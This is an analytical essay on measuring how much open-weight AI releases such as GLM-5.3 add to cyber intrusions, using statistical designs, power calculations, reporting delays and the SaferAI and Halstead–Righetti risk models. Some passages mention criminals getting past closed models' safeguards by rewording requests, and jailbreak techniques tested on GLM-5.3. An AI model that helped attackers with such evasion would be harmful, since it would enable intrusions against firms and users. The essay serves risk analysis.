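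Every attacker can download GLM-5.3, so researchers can't compare attackers who have access to it with attackers who don't. They could compare software products instead, because the model doesn't threaten all software equally. Epoch AI used it to exploit Firefox but failed with Chrome. Researchers could give GLM-5.3 past security fixes from several hundred products and record how often it builds a working exploit for each. Products it often exploits would form the exposed group, and those it rarely exploits would form the comparison group. The researchers should sort the products before looking at any attack data, so that the data can't influence the sorting.

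They should also keep only products on which closed models and older open-weight models do about equally well in both groups. Otherwise, an increase in attacks with Mythos-class closed models could look like an effect of GLM-5.3. The outcome would be the number of intrusions through flaws whose fixes were released in the previous 60 days, since help with writing exploits should matter most for these. The following counts are invented.

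| Software | Intrusions in the month before | Intrusions in the month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 handles it well | 60 | 90 | +30 |
| GLM-5.3 handles it badly | 40 | 50 | +10 |

The estimated effect of 20 extra intrusions assumes that, without the release, the counts in both groups would have risen by the same number. If they would have risen by the same percentage instead, the exposed group's count would have risen 25%, to 75, and the estimated effect would be 15. Counts from earlier months can show which assumption fits better, but they can't prove that it would have continued to hold. All four counts also vary by chance, so an approximate 95% interval for the estimate of 20 runs from −10 to +50.

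Attackers' choices can also distort the estimate. If GLM-5.3 makes the first group easier to attack, and attackers move five intrusions there from the second group, total harm stays the same but the estimated effect rises by ten. The method also misses any help that applies to both groups. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most criminals back, and that private AI agents could help them with many tasks at once. An agent that speeds up the work after a break-in would increase attacks on both kinds of software, and the subtraction would remove that increase from the estimate.

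A control outcome, which is a count that responds to the same background changes but that the release should not affect, helps to detect other causes. One candidate is the number of intrusions through old flaws for which working exploits were public before August. If these intrusions rise as much as those through new flaws, the likely cause is that criminals became more active or investigators more diligent. There should be enough such cases, since Rosendahl found that CVEs from 2025 or earlier made up a third of the exploited flaws in CISA's catalogue.

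This control is imperfect because agents can also help attackers use old exploits on more targets, so subtracting its rise might remove part of the real effect. Reports of lost or stolen laptops containing customer data would avoid that problem. They would reflect changes in reporting rules but not in the number of hackers, so a careful study would use both controls.

### How large a rise would be detectable

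Even with a perfect forecast, chance variation can hide a real effect. Suppose there are normally 100 incidents a month and they occur independently at a steady rate. The counts then follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average, so the standard deviation is √100, or 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the rise must be about 2.8 standard deviations. That is 28 extra incidents in one month. More generally,

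detectable rise per month = 2.8 × √(φμ/n)

Here μ is the normal monthly count, n is the number of months after the release, and φ is the variance divided by the average, which is 1 for Poisson counts. Real attack counts usually have a higher φ. For example, one exploit can lead to hundreds of intrusions in a week, and organisations may report incidents in batches.

| Months after the release | Extra incidents a month needed, Poisson variation | Extra incidents a month needed, four times the variance |
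|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 56 |
| 3 | 16 | 32 |
| 6 | 11 | 23 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume the analyst knows exactly how many incidents would have occurred without the release. They also assume that each month's deviation from the expected count is independent of the last, but a wave of attacks often lasts several months.

A single model's effect could easily be too small to detect. If 10% of attackers adopt it and each of them then carries out 20% more intrusions, the total rises by 2%, or two incidents a month. Detecting that rise would take 196 months of data, more than 16 years, if the counts follow a Poisson distribution. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only about ten weeks after GLM-5.3, and in that time only a rise of about 18 incidents a month or more would be detectable. Google was counting about 18 exploited flaws a month, so detecting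 a rise in a single month would take about 12 more, an increase of two thirds.

A non-significant result doesn't rule out harm. If the first month after a release brought 105 incidents instead of the expected 100, the best estimate would be five extra incidents, with a 95% interval from about −15 to +25. An analyst should report that interval and compare it with how large an increase would matter for policy.

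Losses are even harder to analyse than counts because they vary more. Lambert mentions reports on 29 October that hackers may have stolen billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A theft of that size could exceed the combined losses from a month of ordinary intrusions, whether or not a new model contributed to it. Lambert considers cryptocurrency a poor indicator because the industry has a long history of hacks.

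### Delays between release, attack and discovery

Attackers need time to test a new model and build it into their tools. Victims may then take months to notice a break-in, and investigators may take longer to publish what they find. Suppose GLM-5.3 added 28 attacks a month from the start of September, and victims discovered 20% of attacks in the month they happened, 30% in each of the next two months, and the remaining 20% in the month after that. Victims would discover about 6 extra attacks in September, 14 in October, 22 in November and 28 in December. If the normal count were 100 a month, the chance of detecting the rise in September would be about 9%, compared with 80% if victims discovered every attack in the month it happened.

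This is a serious problem for Lambert's argument of 6 October, which came 39 days after the planned release of the weights. The lack of publicly attributed attacks is even weaker evidence. With no known cases, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of attacks is about three divided by the chance that an attack becomes public and is traced to the model. If that chance was 5% in the first 39 days, the limit was about 60 serious attacks. The lack of known cases was better evidence against an immediate collapse of infrastructure, which would have been hard to miss.

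Analysts can reduce the problem by dating each incident by when the break-in happened instead of when it was reported. The tampering with the backup program's update servers would then count towards April to July instead of October. But the most recent months will always show too few attacks, because victims have not yet discovered many of them. Epidemiologists correct for the same delay in disease reports by dividing the cases known so far by the share they normally know about by that stage. If victims have discovered 24 of September's attacks by the end of the month, and they usually discover 20% by then, the estimate for September is 120 attacks.

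This correction fails if the delay changes. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that Black October had strained the specialists who respond to intrusions, and overworked investigators may take longer to confirm a case. If victims and investigators had found only 16% of a month's attacks by the end of that month, instead of the usual 20%, 120 attacks would produce about 19 known cases. Dividing by 20% would give an estimate of 96, so a rise from the normal 100 attacks to 120 would look like a small fall.

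## Risk models and a worked estimate

Counts of attacks are too noisy to isolate one release, and every other kind of evidence covers only part of the way from a model to a loss. A quantitative risk model joins the parts. The analyst splits the expected loss into factors, estimates each factor from whatever evidence exists, and multiplies them:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

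In December 2025 a team led by SaferAI applied this method to hacking with AI in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The team modelled nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.

### Ransomware against small firms

One scenario concerns criminal groups of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources, who use ransomware supplied by a larger criminal service. They break in through a flaw in a public-facing web application, copy the firm's data, encrypt its computers and demand money. Their targets have 75 to 250 employees and $10–50 million in yearly revenue. The researchers first estimated each factor assuming that AI gives attackers no significant help.

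| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of running malicious code there | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of moving to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
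| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

Most of these numbers come from chains of rough estimates. To count the groups, the researchers assumed that there are 700 criminal affiliates worldwide and that about 200 of them are groups of this size. They then assumed that 40% of those 200 attack firms like these, that 40% of those attackers both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups that do both enter through software flaws, which leaves about ten groups.

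The attack has nine steps that can fail, and it succeeds only if all nine succeed. Three are in the table, and the others include gaining administrator rights and copying the data out. Each step's probability assumes that the previous step succeeded, so the researchers multiplied the nine probabilities to get a 6.4% chance of success. The expected loss is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

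As a check, the researchers scaled up the ransoms in this scenario to an assumed 3,000 criminals worldwide and got about $600 million a year. One estimate of actual payments in 2024 was $813 million. The agreement is encouraging, but it tests only the total, so an overestimate of the number of attempts could offset an underestimate of the success rate.

### From benchmark scores to uplift

The researchers next estimated how AI would change each factor. They used two benchmarks as indicators of a model's ability: Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real vulnerabilities from bug bounty programmes. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. In a typical question, the researchers asked how likely attackers would be to get into the network if they had a model that could solve every BountyBench task up to a certain difficulty.

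Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. In a procedure known as a Delphi study, the experts answered alone, discussed their reasons, and then answered again. One scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to give 50 such answers. According to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

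A Bayesian network combines the answers. It is a diagram in which each quantity is a node and arrows show which quantities depend on which. Here, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the number of attackers, the chance of success at each step and the size of the loss. After the analyst enters a score, a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from one expert's range and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution of possible losses.

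The experts' discussion shows that the link between a model's score and the resulting loss is indirect. Some said the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation is not technical, since LockBit had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new affiliates. Many found it hard to judge from a model's performance on hacking puzzles whether it would help negotiate a ransom. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

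For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five kinds of security expert. They also ran these simulated experts on the small-firm scenario, with the following results.

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile of yearly loss | Most likely loss | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
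| A system that solves all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million is almost equal to the $102 million baseline, but this does not mean that AI made no difference, because the two figures are calculated differently. The baseline multiplies the most likely value of each factor, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is higher. The range is more informative. For the systems of October 2025, its upper end is about 200 times its lower end.

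The human experts expected much larger increases in loss than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups agreed closely on probabilities, but the simulated experts gave estimates up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' narrower and more symmetrical ranges, which cut off the rare large values that raise an average.

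The best systems of October 2025 are now far behind today's best. An open-weight model has since built working attacks on Firefox, so the second row is probably the better guide to late 2026. Both rows assume that defences stay the same. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks that also include nodes for defence. These nodes would draw on evidence such as simulated attacks on a firm's filters and measured response times.

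### Isolating the effect of open weights

None of these figures measures the harm that open weights add, because the researchers compared a world without significant AI use to one in which attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities. They did not distinguish between attackers who evade a closed model's safeguards and those who download an open-weight model. They note that an analyst could add a factor for the chance that an attacker obtains unrestricted access, but they left it out because attackers could still evade the safeguards of even leading closed models.

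To isolate the effect of releasing the new model's weights, the analyst has to run the risk model twice, once with guarded closed models, older open-weight models and the new release all available, and once without only the new release. Suppose that attackers in the ransomware scenario would cause $300 million of loss a year with the new model and $220 million with the best older open-weight one. Suppose also that 60% of attackers can get past the safeguards on an equally capable closed model. Without the release, the expected annual loss would be 0.6 × $300 million + 0.4 × $220 million, or $268 million.

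The release therefore adds $32 million. Measured against the $102 million baseline without AI, it would seem to add $198 million, about six times as much. The result also depends heavily on how many attackers could evade the safeguards. The release would add $56 million if 30% could, and $8 million if 90% could. With the full access that the researchers assumed, it would add nothing, because every attacker could already use the closed model.

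The chance of evading safeguards also varies with the attacker, so a single average may be misleading. Zhang recommends that, before testing a model, developers specify the attacker using six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An analyst could then estimate separate evasion rates for a lone beginner and a well-funded group, for example.

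*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) comes closer to the comparison needed. It covers worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves, and focuses on those that destroy or encrypt data. It estimates that the two most damaging, both from 2017, cost about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya). Both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and another group had leaked. The main obstacle to such an attack is therefore obtaining an exploit that works on widely used software and spreads without any action by the user.

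Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti surveyed security experts and people with strong forecasting records, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round. They asked about an AI model that would let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop such an exploit in three months. Releasing it with open weights and no safeguards would raise expected damage from the first major worm by roughly $1–10 billion a year. This increase includes the effects of both greater capability and open release, because the baseline assumed no further progress in AI.

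Survey respondents also considered two alternatives for the same model: keeping it closed with safeguards, or giving vetted defenders access four months before an open release. The median respondent in each group expected both policies to reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. They thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, and several doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders. So even a survey directly about open weights gives stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

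### A bound for 1,000 intrusions

A much simpler model can show how little the evidence narrows the answer for attacker use. Take 1,000 successful intrusions in a year, and ask how many would not have happened that year without the year's new open-weight releases:

added intrusions = 1,000 × M × W × S

M is the share of intrusions in which an AI model was material to success. W is the share of those in which the model was open-weight. S is the share of those in which the attacker had no adequate substitute, such as a guarded closed model, an older open-weight model, ordinary hacking tools or hired help. The ranges below are illustrative judgements.

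| Share | Low | High | Evidence that bears on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M: a model was material | 5% | 40% | Human trials, and threat reports on how attackers use models | Volunteers and simulated networks differ from criminals and real firms |
| W: the model was open-weight | 10% | 60% | Incident records and attackers' recovered files | Private use rarely leaves a record |
| S: no adequate substitute | 5% | 50% | Capability tests, the open–closed lag and tests of safeguards | No trial has compared an open-weight model with a guarded closed one |

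Multiplying the low values gives 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.25 added intrusions. The high values give 1,000 × 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.50, or 120. The new releases would account for between 0.025% and 12% of intrusions, a 480-fold range.

The limits are not firm. In the penetration-testing trial with DeepSeek's model, about three quarters of the assisted participants' successes inside the network would not have happened within eight hours without the model. If most criminals used such agents and gained as much, M would exceed 40%. But criminals often get in with stolen passwords or old exploits, and a model may add little in those cases. An upper limit of 40% allows for a large effect without assuming that one trial on one network applies everywhere.

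S is the least certain of the three. Better forensic work could improve the estimate of W, and more trials could improve the estimate of M, but S depends on what an attacker would have done in a situation that never arose. The available evidence is also mixed. The man in Ethiopia got past the safeguards of two closed models by rewording his requests, and the suspect in the South Korean campaign also used Claude Code. But in Anthropic's tests, the techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards all failed against Claude. If older open-weight models would have been good enough in every case, both S and the result would be zero.

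Each share must be measured within the group of intrusions it multiplies. Suppose a model was material in 200 of 1,000 intrusions, and attackers used open-weight models in 300 of the 1,000. Multiplying 1,000 by 20% and then by 30% would give 60 intrusions in which an open-weight model was material. But if attackers prefer open-weight models for the work that depends most on AI, the true number could be 120. W must therefore be the open-weight share of the 200 intrusions in which a model was material.

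The bound measures gross harm, and it leaves out intrusions that the releases only moved to an earlier date in the same year.

### A separate calculation for accidental flaws

The estimate for accidental flaws uses a flaw rate and an amount of code. In Veracode's tests, 44.5% of answers from open-weight models and 43.1% of those from closed models contained a flaw. These rates apply to security-sensitive functions, not to code in general.

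Suppose developers write 10,000 such functions with open-weight models and would otherwise have used closed ones. At the measured rates, the functions contain 4,450 flaws instead of 4,310, an increase of 140. The table also shows results for both ends of the approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the rates, and for developers who write 10% more code because the open-weight model is cheaper.

| Amount of code | Open-to-closed ratio of 0.8 | Measured rates | Ratio of 1.3 |
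|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 862 fewer flaws | 140 more | 1,293 more |
| 10% more | 517 fewer | 585 more | 1,853 more |

The 10% is an assumption. For AI in general, the estimate combines a 30% rise in software releases with the interval from the small patching trial, which found 0.46 to 1.71 times as many failures with an assistant. Multiplying them gives 0.6 to 2.2 times as many flaws as hand-written software. This range is too wide to show whether flaws increase.

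The 140 extra flaws can't be added directly to the intrusions in the earlier bound, because most flaws never lead to an intrusion and a few lead to many. Both results must first be converted to dollar losses. Suppose half of the extra flaws survive review, one successful intrusion occurs for every 1,000 surviving flaws, and each intrusion costs $815,000, the average ransom and recovery cost in the ransomware scenario. The 140 flaws then add about $57,000 of expected loss. At the same average cost, the earlier bound for attacker use becomes about $200,000 to $98 million.

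Even these dollar figures can be added only if they describe the same software, victims and year. Ten thousand functions and 1,000 intrusions are unrelated round numbers, so an analyst would first have to scale both to, say, one country's yearly total and remove any intrusion that appears in both results.

### Which inputs drive the result

The simplest sensitivity analysis varies one input, holds the others fixed, and measures how much the result changes. In the ransomware baseline, increasing the number of active groups from 1 to 40 raises the yearly loss from $10 million to $410 million. Varying the number of attempts moves it from $38 million to $256 million. A better count of active groups would therefore improve the estimate more than a better count of attempts.

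If we set the fixed inputs to the geometric midpoints of their ranges (14% for M, 24% for W and 16% for S), the estimate for the 1,000 intrusions is 5.5 added intrusions.

| Input varied | Range | Added intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| M: a model was material | 5–40% | 1.9 to 15.5 |
| W: the model was open-weight | 10–60% | 2.2 to 13.4 |
| S: no adequate substitute | 5–50% | 1.7 to 17.3 |

S contributes the most to the uncertainty, but not by much, so no single study would settle the question. If a trial narrowed S to between 15% and 25%, the full range would still run from 0.75 to 60 intrusions, an 80-fold difference. The SaferAI team similarly found that all four main factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in its nine scenarios.

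Varying one input at a time can mislead when inputs depend on each other. In the ransomware model, one estimate of attempts came from dividing the number of successful attacks by an assumed success rate of about 10%. If the true rate were 5%, the same number of successful attacks would imply twice as many attempts, and the expected loss would not change. An analyst who halved the success rate but left the number of attempts unchanged would wrongly halve the expected loss.

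Dependence among the three shares also affects how likely extreme results are. Suppose every value of M, W and S within its range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale. If the shares are independent, 90% of the results fall between about 1 and 30 added intrusions, because the shares are seldom all low or all high. If they rise and fall together, the 90% range widens to about 0.3 to 88. This might happen because investigators overlook attackers who run models privately, which could lead them to underestimate all three shares. Better closed models could instead raise M while lowering S, since more attackers would depend on AI but fewer would lack a substitute, and this would narrow the range.

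A different test asks how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away an observed relationship. If users of a model have RR times the risk of non-users, epidemiologists calculate a figure called the E-value:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In an earlier example, criminal groups with a model carried out three times as many intrusions as groups without one. The E-value is 3 + √6, or about 5.4. This means a trait such as ambition could explain the whole difference if it were 5.4 times as common among groups with the model and multiplied a group's intrusions by 5.4. Such a trait is quite possible because criminals choose their own tools.

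Confounding of this kind could move M across most of its range. If attackers used a model in half of all intrusions, a relative risk of 3 would make M about 33%. In the same example, adjusting for how active the groups were before they had the model reduced the relative risk to 1.2, which would lower M to about 8% and the estimate of added intrusions to a quarter.

Vibe-coded commits have 3.8 times the rate of security warnings, which gives an E-value of 7.1, so a confounder would have to be strong to explain the difference. But an E-value only addresses confounding. Faulty measurement, such as a scanner rule that flags minor weaknesses, could still explain much of the difference.

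### Whether guessed inputs give false precision

SaferAI uses the history of nuclear safety to argue for publishing uncertain numbers. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island developed from such events. The study also stated its assumptions in writing, so critics could correct specific ones.

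Unlike reactors, attackers respond to a risk estimate, which weakens the comparison. A commenter on the summary, whom SaferAI calls Fabien in its reply, pointed out that attacks could multiply if they became very profitable, while heavy losses would push firms to improve their defences. A model that multiplies independent factors misses both effects. Fabien would rather ask experts to estimate the total loss directly, since they can account for these effects. He also thinks agreement on narrow questions can hide disagreement about the model that combines the answers.

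SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from. Statistical tools can link the factors, but experts would also have to estimate how strong each link is. The team acknowledged that it had not yet tested its models against real incidents, and advised against basing decisions on the paper's exact figures.

Asking both kinds of question is better than asking only one. Halstead and Righetti did, and the direct answers also implied a substantial increase in risk, of roughly three to five times. This agreement is some reassurance that they combined the factors sensibly. But the answers could also agree if the respondents shared an error, and all of them had read an early version of the report. The median expert expected AI to reach the survey's threshold for writing exploits in 2031, which Halstead and Righetti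 already consider too late.

A single number would be falsely precise. For 1,000 intrusions, the range of 0.25 to 120 has a geometric midpoint of 5.5, but using the arithmetic midpoints of the three ranges gives 22. The evidence doesn't favour either figure, so headlining one would present a choice of arithmetic as a finding. The range of 0.25 to 120 is also not a confidence interval, because its limits didn't come from sampling or a survey.

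The range is worth publishing because people already make these guesses without stating them. People who say that open weights add almost nothing to cybercrime are assuming that at least one of the shares, usually S, is low, while those who call them a major cause are assuming that all three are fairly high. Writing the shares down shows which assumption they disagree about, and a reader who rejects a limit can replace it and recalculate. For example, if S could be as low as 1%, the bottom of the range would fall from 0.25 to 0.05 intrusions while the top stayed at 120.
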